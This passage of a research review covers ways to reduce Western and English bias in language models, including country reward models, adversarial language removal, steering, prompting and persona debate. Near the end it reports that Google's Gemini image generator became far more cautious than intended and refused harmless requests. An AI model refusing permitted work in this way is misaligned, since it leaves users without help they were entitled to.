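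Naming the group in the prompt removes the conflict, as in the five-country test, but only for answers to such prompts. Another option is a separate reward model for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) built these for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico, from the PRISM data. They started with a general reward model and kept mainly the comparisons on which it disagreed with a country's raters. They then gave less weight to the strongest disagreements, which they thought were more likely to be errors or extreme preferences.

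Before training on a country's data, the smaller of Oh and colleagues' two general reward models predicted raters' choices with an average accuracy of 58.6%. Accuracy rose to 62.1% after training on all of a country's data and to 63.4% with the new method, which used only a third to a half of the data. But where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the new reward models matched the raters' choices only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on these comparisons as a sign of bias. Still, their method makes mainstream preferences the standard and weakens a country's influence where its people differ most from that standard.

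For default answers, the best solution may be a response that both groups accept. The film-review experiment worked because a review can be both short and positive. Similarly, a reply to a grieving person could ask whether they would welcome religious comfort, which might suit both Amina and Ben. Worst-group training can favor such a reply only if raters have seen one, so the method depends on the varied responses that negatively correlated sampling is meant to produce.

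No developer appears to have documented training a deployed model with a worst-group objective across countries or cultures. The main tests used research models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger models is unknown. In technical reports, "GRPO" usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method in which a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt, so a mention of it is not evidence of worst-group training.

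## Training against an adversary to remove language and culture signals

Here, "adversarial training" means training a model to fool a detector that identifies a signal, such as the input language, from the model's internal representations. Like "GRPO", the term has other meanings. In computer vision it often means training on inputs with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes, so that the model becomes robust to them. Some developers use it for training on failures that people have deliberately searched for. Worst-group training is also adversarial in the sense that the model and the group weights are optimized against each other.

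A model with no internal trace of the difference between Arabic and English cannot serve Arabic speakers worse because of their language, which is why removing that trace appeals to people trying to correct English dominance. The drawback is that Arabic speakers sometimes need a different answer from English speakers, and a model without that trace cannot give them one.

### How the encoder and the detector compete

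Suppose a company has many English reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative, but only unlabelled Arabic text. *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-part system for this situation. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation. A sentiment classifier predicts the label from this representation, and a language detector uses it to predict whether the text was English or Arabic. The sentiment classifier learns only from the labelled English reviews, while the detector learns from texts in both languages.

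Without the detector, the encoder might represent English praise and Arabic praise quite differently, and the sentiment classifier would recognise only the English kind. To prevent this, the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimise

task loss − λ × detector loss,

while the detector minimises its own loss. The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the detector does badly, and λ sets how much this matters compared with getting the sentiment right.

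For example, let the detector's loss be −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct language. With one encoder, the task loss is 0.40 and p is 90%, so the detector's loss is 0.11. With another, the task loss is 0.45 and p is 50%, so the detector's loss is 0.69. Training selects the second encoder when λ is above about 0.085, even though it is slightly worse at judging English sentiment.

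Gradient reversal is a simple way to train all three parts at once. After each batch of texts, the training program works backwards from the losses to calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would change the loss. The program adjusts the detector's parameters to lower the detector's loss. Before the detector's gradient reaches the encoder, an extra layer multiplies it by −λ, so the program adjusts the encoder's parameters to raise the detector's loss. The layer changes nothing when text passes forward through the model.

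Chen and colleagues found gradient reversal unstable because the encoder tended to learn faster than the detector. Their main version instead uses a detector that scores English texts high and Arabic texts low, and an encoder that narrows the gap between the two average scores. They also updated the detector five times for every encoder update.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on Arabic social media posts from 48.0% to 54.5%, compared with 75.6% on English reviews. Translating the Arabic into English first gave 52.5%, but the test set had only 600 sentences, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence from Chinese is stronger because the test set had 10,000 reviews. With five possible ratings, accuracy on those reviews rose from 29.1% to 42.5%, compared with 39.7% using translation.

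The objective doesn't guarantee that matching meanings end up together. An encoder could prevent the detector from telling Arabic and English apart even if it placed Arabic praise among English complaints, as long as the two languages overlapped overall. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from word representations that already placed translations near each other. With random starting representations, accuracy on Chinese was 34.4%.

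### What it achieved

Later encoders already shared much more across languages, which left less for an adversary to improve. In *Cross-lingual Dependency Parsing with Unlabeled Auxiliary Languages*, Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used labelled English sentences to train a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. They added unlabelled French or Russian sentences and a language detector, then tested the parser on 29 languages. With multilingual BERT, a Google model pretrained on text in about 100 languages, the average share of words attached correctly rose from 73.34% to 73.55% with French and 73.88% with Russian. With Russian, accuracy rose 1.68 points for Arabic and fell 0.42 points for English.

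Even these gains seem to come at least partly from exposure to more text, rather than entirely from hiding the language. Ahmad and colleagues also trained encoders on the same sentences to make the language easy to detect. With older word representations in place of BERT, this still raised the average by 0.25 to 0.43 points, depending on the added language, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for adversarial training.

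The gains were sometimes much larger. Keung, Lu and Bhardwaj (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Contextual Embeddings for Zero-resource Cross-lingual Classification and NER*, trained multilingual BERT to sort news articles into four topics, using 1,000 labelled English articles. Adding a language adversary raised accuracy from 79.8% to 88.1% in German and from 73.5% to 85.7% in French. The same method made almost no difference when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in Spanish and Dutch. Hiding the language suits topic classification because an article about a football match is about sport in any language.

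All of these models produced labels or sentence structures. But a chatbot has to reply in the user's language, so it can't discard language information altogether.

### Recovering the removed signal

If a detector performs no better than chance, that might suggest the signal is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this by training a new detector after the main model had finished learning. Their models classified tweets by sentiment, and they used African American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for the writer's race. Half the tweets were in each variety, so guessing the variety would be right 50% of the time.

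At the end of training, the original adversary was right 49.0% of the time. The new detector, which had the same design and used the same tweets, was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. A detector reached 64.5% when there was no adversary during training, so the method removed only some of the signal. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

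This is likely because the encoder is trained against only one adversary, which is still learning, while a new detector can train on a representation that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg also found evidence that rare words kept some of the signal because they appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove it. This would be a particular problem for languages with little text.

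Ahmad and colleagues' parser had a similar weakness. A new classifier could identify a sentence's language from among seven with 37% to 62% accuracy, whereas guessing would give 14%. But this was a hard test, because each encoder had been trained to hide the difference between English and only one other language.

Making the adversary stronger helps up to a point. With five adversaries, the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's new detector fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the main model could not learn its task. For the different task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that 20 adversaries consistently removed more of an unwanted signal than one did. Longer representations needed more adversaries, which is discouraging for using this method on large language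 models.

Several adversaries can all learn to look for the same clue. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) discouraged this with a penalty that grows when two adversaries process the text in similar ways. The experiment again used tweets in the two varieties of English, but the training data was skewed so that 80% of happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of sad ones were in Standard American English. A model could then score well in training by judging the dialect instead of the mood. The table shows results on balanced test data. The gap is the percentage-point difference between the two varieties in how often the model recognised a happy tweet.

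| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between varieties | New detector, from internal representation | New detector, from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several similar adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries gave the smallest gap, and the model became more accurate because it stopped relying on a misleading clue. But a new detector could identify the dialect from the internal representation about 85% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the pretrained encoder, which they did not retrain. A different technique, which removes directions that reveal the dialect, cut that figure to 66.6% but left a gap of 25.1 points. Developers who care about a model's answers therefore have to measure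 them directly, because detecting a signal inside the model is a separate test from finding its effect in the answers.

### When the answer should depend on the language

Even perfect removal would help only with some questions. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analysed what happens when the encoder, the task model and the detector all have unlimited capacity. The encoder then minimises

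H(answer | representation) − γ × H(signal | representation),

where H is the remaining uncertainty and γ plays the role of λ. It tries to make the answer as certain as possible and the signal as uncertain as possible. If the signal has nothing to do with the answer, the encoder can reach both goals at once. If the answer depends on the signal, it has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and the developer's choice of γ decides how much.

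"How much of the body is water?" is an easy case because the answer is the same in Greek and in English, so a model that learned it from English text should be able to give it to a Greek speaker. "What is the emergency number?" is harder. Suppose 70% of the people asking are Americans writing in English, who need 911, and 30% are Greeks writing in Greek, who need 112. A model with access to the language can answer everyone correctly. But if adversarial training, meant only to treat the languages alike, has removed the language from the representation and the question contains no other clue, the most accurate single answer is the majority's, 911, which is wrong for every Greek.

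Speech researchers still use gradient reversal. *LASE* (2026) describes a system for recognising a speaker across English, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses the same technique. Their problem is relatively easy because a speaker's identity does not change with the language spoken, so the correct answer never depends on the signal that the adversary removes.

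The language of a question is a useful clue when the question is about a place. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) measured this effect across about 80 models and 13 locales. Models often do worse in a local language because they are less fluent in it, so the study compared questions about local culture with questions unrelated to any culture. Suppose switching from English to Korean lowers a model's score by 10 points on neutral questions but only 4 on questions about Korea. Korean then gives the model a 6-point advantage in recalling what it knows about Korea, but its weaker fluency hides that advantage. The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings.

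Users could name their country instead, which would still give the model a clue after an adversary had hidden the language. According to *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models give better local answers when an English prompt names the culture than when a prompt in the local language leaves it implicit. But naming the culture also made the answers more stereotypical. And someone who asks in Greek for an emergency number can't reasonably be expected to specify that they mean the one in Greece.

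Changing the prompt's language changes a model's default opinions very little, as Durmus and colleagues found in Russian and Wedgwood and colleagues found in newer models. Hiding the language would therefore remove only a small difference between the answers. It would not correct the lean they share, because the objective rewards similar answers across languages and contains no information about what any population thinks. A model that gave the same American-sounding advice about marriage in English, Arabic and Hindi would fully satisfy the objective.

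### What uniformity costs in a large language model

The best evidence on this trade-off in a large language model comes from research on cross-lingual alignment, which tries to make a model represent the same content similarly in every language. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tests methods that pursue the same uniformity as adversarial training, but without training a detector.

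The researchers tested a pretrained version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, using two multiple-choice tests. Global MMLU tested shared knowledge with academic and professional questions whose answers should not vary by language. BLEnD tested local knowledge with questions about everyday life in particular places. The researchers deleted phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the language was the only clue to the place.

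They compared four methods:

- Multilingual instruction tuning trains the model on 6,000 English examples and their machine translations.
- Middle-layer alignment adds a loss that pulls the representations of a sentence and its translation together and pushes unrelated sentences apart.
- Cross-lingual optimisation is a form of preference tuning in which the model learns to prefer an answer in the question's language to the same answer in another language.
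- English steering requires no training. While the model processes a question, it shifts the internal representation in the direction that separates English questions from their translations.

Every method raised average accuracy on shared knowledge, by 2.3 points with middle-layer alignment, 1.9 with cross-lingual optimisation, 0.9 with instruction tuning and 0.3 with English steering. Every method also lowered average accuracy on local knowledge. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered it most, by 3.4 points, and instruction tuning least. The two methods that most improved accuracy on shared knowledge also tended to reduce accuracy on local knowledge the most.

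About 40% of the BLEnD questions included an option associated with the United States or Britain. After each of the three kinds of training, the model became more likely to choose that option, even though the questions were not in English. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern of American answers to local questions, but here the model had to choose one option and could not add an American answer to the local one.

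Uniform representations may not explain the whole loss. The training examples were machine-translated English conversations, so they probably carried English speakers' assumptions into all six languages, and the experiment had no comparison model trained on conversations originally written in those languages. Alignment itself still seems to reduce accuracy on local knowledge somewhat, because English steering adds no such examples and yet lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 46.90% to 46.45%, a much smaller drop than 3.4 points.

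### Steering at two depths

Han and colleagues next tested whether the local knowledge had disappeared or had only become harder to reach. They compared the model's internal representations of the same question with and without its local context, for example with "in Greece" and without it. The average difference gave them a localising direction, following the method in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They could then add this direction to questions that named no place:

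new representation = old representation + 2 × localising direction.

In the instruction-tuned model, this raised accuracy on local knowledge from 46.90% to 48.12%, so the model still contained at least some of that knowledge. Accuracy on shared knowledge fell slightly, from 59.74% to 59.60%.

The conflict depends on which of Gemma's 48 layers the shift is applied to. In the earlier layers, the English and localising directions were closely related, so adding one interfered with the other. In deeper layers they were nearly perpendicular, so moving along one hardly changed the position along the other. Consistent with this, when each layer was tried separately, English steering worked best at layer 20 and localising at layer 28.

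A remedy called surgical steering applies the English shift at layer 20 and the localising shift at layer 28. Both shifts apply to every question, so nobody has to sort questions into shared and local ones first. On the instruction-tuned model, the combination beat English steering on shared knowledge and improved local knowledge. It also improved both kinds of knowledge in the other two trained models. All three models became less likely to choose the American or British option, by up to 4 points.

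The trade-off remained. The most strongly aligned models responded least to steering, and the trained models still chose the American or British option more often than the original did. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently erased some cultural knowledge, but the evidence does not establish this, because a single shift at one layer may be too crude to recover everything the model still contains. The gains could also be smaller in practice, since the researchers calculated and tested each direction on different questions from the same benchmark.

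### The missing test on viewpoints

No published study appears to have trained a large language model against a language or culture adversary and then measured whose opinions its answers match. The nearest experiment is *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology* (2020), which used gradient reversal on BERT. The model classified whether a text was relevant to a social topic, while the adversary predicted the political group behind it. Hiding the group makes sense for this task because relevance should not depend on the writer's politics. But this model only classifies other people's writing. In a chatbot, hiding political or cultural groups could damage steered answers, which require the model to distinguish a Democrat's view from a Republican's.

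Research on large language models has largely moved to alignment without a detector. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) used four models that send each token to a few of many specialised components, called experts. They trained the models to use similar experts for a sentence and its English translation. This raised average benchmark scores by 0.9 points across 14 model-language combinations, compared with ordinary training on the same text. The averages mix shared and local knowledge, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

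Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, try to keep the language information while aligning everything else. They use a single formula, without adversarial training, to find the part of each representation that a linear detector could use to identify the language. They set that part aside, move the remainder towards the representation of the English translation, and then add the language part back. Steering a model this way improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points, and the model still replied in the right language, but the method requires an English translation of every question. Models trained to imitate the result don't need translations when they are used, and they beat earlier alignment methods in 11 of 18 comparisons.

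However, a model can reply in Greek without giving the answer that is correct for Greece. Yamamoto and colleagues tested factual recall, academic knowledge and reading comprehension, but not whether answers still varied correctly from place to place. The part they aligned with English could include the local knowledge that Han and colleagues saw models lose. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to stay neutral only when the prompt contains no cultural cue.

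To test the effect on viewpoints directly, researchers could add a third copy of the model to the two-copy comparison suggested for multilingual pretraining data. This copy would train on the same added text, but against a language adversary. Researchers would have to compare the answers with opinion in each country, because the answers could become more alike by all moving closer to American opinion.

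## Adjusting outputs without retraining

Adding a sentence to a prompt requires no training data or access to a model's parameters. Running the same model several times and combining the answers takes more computation, but still far less than training. A training method is therefore worth the extra data and computation only if it does better than these adjustments.

### Naming a country

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues tried the simplest way to adjust outputs without retraining, changing the prompt. They asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer each GlobalOpinionQA question. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to opinion in that country.

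Durmus and colleagues warned that a closer match can still contain stereotypes. Naming Russia in the question about sex between unmarried adults led the model to overstate disapproval. The generated explanation was that Russians hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christian morality forbids sex outside marriage. They suggested that the model was trained on too little text about the country to learn more than superficial associations.

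Tao and colleagues tested country prompts for 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was an average human being born and living in that country or territory. The table shows the average distance on the cultural map between the model's position and the real one.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries and territories that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
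| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. GPT-3 improved for almost as many countries as GPT-4 Turbo, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.94.

With GPT-4o, naming the country in the prompt cut the distance for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. But it raised the distance for Finland, which had been one of the best-matched countries, from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Fine-tuning redistributed bias in a similar way in the Bielik experiment, but the effect of prompting is easier to undo. A prompt about Jordan doesn't affect answers about Finland, so a developer can name the country only where it helps. The developer has to test each country to find out, because the distance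 can also grow for countries that didn't start near the default, as it did for Taiwan, from 2.40 to 3.94.

Later studies also found that results improved on average but not for every country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the test to open-weight models and used software to optimise the prompts. Optimisation could improve the average match further, but it still failed for some countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) covers eight models and six countries. Country prompts reduced the total distance for seven of the models, but the United States remained the best-matched country and France did worse than expected.

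A prompt that names a country can only draw on what the model has learned about that country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measured this knowledge using a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each placing an everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. The study asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

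The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting, with average correlations between predicted and real ratings of 0.23 to 0.33. Their predictions were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. Naming a country can therefore exaggerate its differences from other countries on one subject and understate them on another.

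Eriksson and colleagues also asked the four models for ratings without naming a society. These default ratings resembled the models' predictions for the United States more than they resembled Americans' real ratings. In three models, the defaults were closest to that model's predictions for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their real ratings matched each model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

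The wording of the prompt matters too. Stating the user's country, which a company may already know, did little in the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues. It changed the match with survey answers by between −0.007 and +0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Asking the model to predict how someone from that country would answer improved the match by 0.019 to 0.075.

When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to predict how an average person in a country would respond, the answers moved closer to the country's average but became less varied. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the full range of human answers rose from 0.435 to 0.451, a slightly worse match.

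### Asking in the local language

Someone in Hanoi may never mention Vietnam to a chatbot but will probably write in Vietnamese. If the language alone brought answers closer to local opinion, prompts would not need to name a country. Studies have found conflicting results on whether it does.

The most favorable evidence comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which tested eight models on ten countries and eight languages. It compared prompts in English and the local language, using three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that told the model to pretend to be from the country, and one that also gave five examples of the country's real answer distributions. The local language helped in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompt type. This figure appears to include even tiny gains, such as GPT-5's rise from 0.9129 to 0.9130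 for Germany when told to pretend to be German.

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked open-ended questions about daily life, such as food, festivals and etiquette, and used language models to judge whether each answer favored a particular culture. With ordinary prompting methods in Chinese, 38% to 48% of answers leaned towards East Asia, and 8% to 14% still leaned towards the West. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by an average of 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the 26 models they tested got worse, including those built for Arabic.

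The three studies differed in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Liu and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zahraei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages compared with English | Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic, Persian, Turkish |
| Source of the questions | Official survey translations | Written for the study in both languages | Machine translations checked by bilingual speakers |
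| Model's answer | A percentage for each option | Free text | One point on a scale |
| What scores well | Matching the country's answer distribution | Favoring no culture | Matching the country's average |

The results from Liu and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues are compatible because the two studies had opposite goals. If a question in Chinese produces a more Chinese answer, Liu and colleagues count it as a success, while Tan and colleagues count it as bias. Whether the shift is good localisation or a new imbalance depends on whether the user wanted a local answer. A user in Shanghai who asks what to cook for a festival may well want one.

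The conflict between the findings of Liu and colleagues and those of Zahraei and colleagues is harder to resolve, since both studies compared models' answers with national surveys. The findings may differ because a language does not always identify a country. Liu and colleagues chose only countries where the survey had used a single language. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, 14 of the 16 countries share Arabic, and the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 66.5% of questions asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

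But this cannot be the main reason for the loss of accuracy. Arabic lost the least, while Persian and Turkish lost the most, even though each of those two languages belonged to only one country in the study. Weaker language ability is a more likely explanation, especially as many of the 26 models were small. Zahraei and colleagues could not separate the effect of language ability from that of cultural understanding.

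The form of the answer may also matter. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded single answers and found almost no benefit from the local language, although their languages included Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Liu and colleagues had models state percentages, which tests how well a model can describe a population, so the language may only have indicated which population was meant.

Poor translation could also hide a benefit of prompting in another language. Durmus and colleagues used the model itself to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, though native speakers checked the results. When they asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model's answer favored free speech. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, its answer was that the government should be able to prevent such statements, the view of 57%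 of Turkish respondents.

Eriksson and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using their survey's own translations and naming the society in both languages. In a test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the local language raised the average correlation with real ratings by 0.04 to 0.12. This suggests a modest benefit, but the differences it added between societies did not always match the real ones. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

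Naming a country in an English prompt may bring a model's answers closer to that country's culture than prompting in its language does. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a survey that scores countries on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China's scores by 15.2%, while naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 29.8%. Doing both reduced it by only 21.5%. The two DeepSeek models, though built in China, stayed closer to the United States' scores than to China's under every prompt.

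Liu and colleagues found that naming the country and prompting in its language did work better together than either did alone. For China, the average match across their models was 0.812 with a plain English prompt, 0.836 with an English prompt that named China, 0.837 with a Chinese prompt that didn't name it, and 0.859 with a Chinese prompt that did. A developer can't assume that combining the methods will help, but testing all four prompts takes little effort.

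### Language and political neutrality

A model's political position can change between languages without moving closer to local opinion. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and healthcare. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the passages for and against, then placed the responses to neutral requests on a scale between them.

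The prompt's language accounted for about 7.4% of all variation in these neutral positions, topic for 3.1% and the choice of model for 1.4%. The remaining 88% came from differences among passages with the same model, language and topic, mainly because each passage came from a differently worded prompt. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's position in any language.

This is consistent with the small effect of language on survey answers. Language has a large influence here only compared with the choice of model, and the models are similar to one another. The average of ten models predicted fairly well how the eleventh would vary across languages and topics (correlation 0.61).

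No language had a consistent political lean that a developer could subtract. Nearly all the effect of language depended on the topic, so two languages could be far apart on democracy but close together, or in the opposite order, on another topic. Some of the effect may also come from the wording of the translation. Replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" within one language moved the neutral position by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

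Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model only with its own arguments, not with public opinion. If a Spanish passage on immigration is closer to the case in favor than an English one, the study doesn't establish which better represents speakers of either language. But its results show that a developer who checks political neutrality only in English will miss much of the variation users encounter.

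### Combining several personas

A prompt that names one country helps only when someone wants that country's view. To make default answers less Western, Tan and colleagues had a model play several people from different cultures before giving one answer. Their five personas were a Dutch urban planner, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a Kenyan public health worker, a Jordanian caterer and an Indian engineer. The method has three steps:

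1. Each persona answers the question from its own cultural background.
2. Each persona reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping some differences.
3. The model combines the five revised answers into one.

This method requires 11 responses from the model instead of one. With GPT-4o, a question that had led to an answer about one culture's food could produce examples from several, such as mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. The result is close to Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question.

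Eight language models judged GPT-4o's answers to 100 English questions. On average, the share they rated culturally unbiased rose from 47.6% to 57.6%, but their ratings differed widely.

| Judge | Ordinary answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% |
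| GLM-4 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 51.0% | 77.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's ratings alone would suggest that debate made the answers more biased. GPT-4o's ratings showed the largest gain, but it was judging its own answers. Excluding GPT-4o's ratings lowers the average gain from 10.0 points to 6.6. Tan and colleagues instead recommend a vote among judges with different cultural personas, which rated 69% of answers unbiased before debate and 86% after. This vote counts a tie between "no bias" and any other label as "no bias", and still relies on language models to recognise bias.

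In a test with Qwen 32B as the judge, the share of unbiased answers rose from 53% after one round of debate to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three. Tan and colleagues suspect that the third round removed useful cultural detail. They ran each test only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The choice of personas also limits the result. One Dutch woman represents the West, and no persona comes from Latin America. The prompts list each persona's values, such as "filial piety" and "face-saving" for the student from Guangzhou, so they can introduce stereotypes before the debate begins. The judges looked for signs of cultural preference but did not check whether people from those cultures recognised their views in the answer.

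Several personas can also represent disagreement within one country. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used survey data to describe a young, a middle-aged and an older group, plus the country as a whole. They measured how strongly the model favored one of two options over the other under each description, then averaged the results without having the personas debate.

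Their method is cautious when the personas disagree. If *d* is the true gap between the model's default and the country's preference, *v* is the variance among personas and *N* is their number, the best fraction of the average correction to apply is

d² / (d² + v/N).

With *d* = 1 and four personas, the fraction of the correction to apply is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. Because *d* isn't known in advance, the researchers used an approximate rule that also applies less of the correction when the correction seems unreliable.

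Researchers tested a way to bring a model's answers closer to a chosen country's preferences without retraining the model. They used seven open-weight models, dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare in a crash, and human preferences from 20 countries. The method reduced the mismatch between the models' answers and human preferences by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. A paragraph describing the country's values hardly changed the answers. Most of the gain came from using several personas and pooling decisions already made for the same country, rather than from the more complicated parts of the method. The method needs the model's score for each option, which many chatbots do not provide, and it produces an answer for one chosen country rather than a balanced default.

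### When a correction ignores context

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot and within three weeks stopped it from producing pictures of people. Gizmodo's *google says it got it wrong over its ai imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show white people. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the tool had "shown bias" and that this was unacceptable.

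Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google wanted the feature to work well for users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see people of more than one ethnicity. But Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused harmless requests.

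Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant changing the model's parameters or altering users' prompts, so the episode may not have involved an output adjustment in the strict sense. Either could cause the mistake. Showing a range of people is a reasonable default when a prompt leaves their appearance open, but it is wrong when the user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or when the historical setting limits who could have been there.

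The system has to use the context of a prompt to determine whether to add ethnic variety. A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity, but the date and the army make some pictures inaccurate, so an exception for prompts that mention ethnicity would not have been enough.

Rules for text can fail in the same way. An instruction to include several cultures in every answer would help someone who wants ideas for a festive meal, but it would make an answer about what Koreans traditionally eat at the harvest festival worse.

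## Testing a corrected model

A corrected model can achieve a better average match while doing worse for some groups or giving less varied answers. Developers therefore need an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks that the model must pass before release. They should set the passing limits before seeing any results and use the same prompts before and after the correction.

### Six checks

The test should start with questions the model did not see in training, to catch a model that has memorised survey answers but learned little about the people who gave them. Rewording a training question does not make it new. CultureLLM was trained on reworded World Values Survey questions, so a good score on that survey may partly reflect answers it has already seen. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, removed the survey's questions from GlobalOpinionQA for this reason before comparing fine-tuning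 methods. It is safer to hold out whole topics, for instance by training on work and religion and testing on family and politics.

Changing a question so that its correct answer reverses is also a useful test. In *MCEval*, Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models whether giving a friend in China a clock as a birthday present respects the friend's traditions. The correct answer is no, but it becomes yes if the present is a box of tea. Across 13 cultures, DeepSeek-V3 answered 87.2% of the original English questions correctly but only 50.0% of the reversed ones. When the researchers changed an irrelevant detail, such as the guest's nationality, it still scored 84.8%. They attribute such drops to test data leaking into training, but a model that tends to give both versions the same answer would produce the same pattern. In either case, scores on the original questions alone would overstate what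 the model knows.

The developer should next test default and steered answers separately, to catch a correction that works only when the prompt names a country. Real users often give weaker clues. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses six versions of each conversation, ranging from no information about the user's background to an explicit statement of it. Many of the questions concern temperatures, distances or prices, where a suitable reply uses the user's units or currency.

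Checking the worst-served group as well as the average shows whether the correction has moved bias from one group to another. This requires two numbers: the largest distance for any group after the correction, and the largest increase in distance for any group. Without the second, a large loss for a well-served group could go unnoticed because another group is still worse off. Where the survey has enough respondents, the groups should also be smaller than whole countries.

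To catch flattening, the developer should compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers within each group. The developer should also check that the model's answers still differ between groups about as much as people's do.

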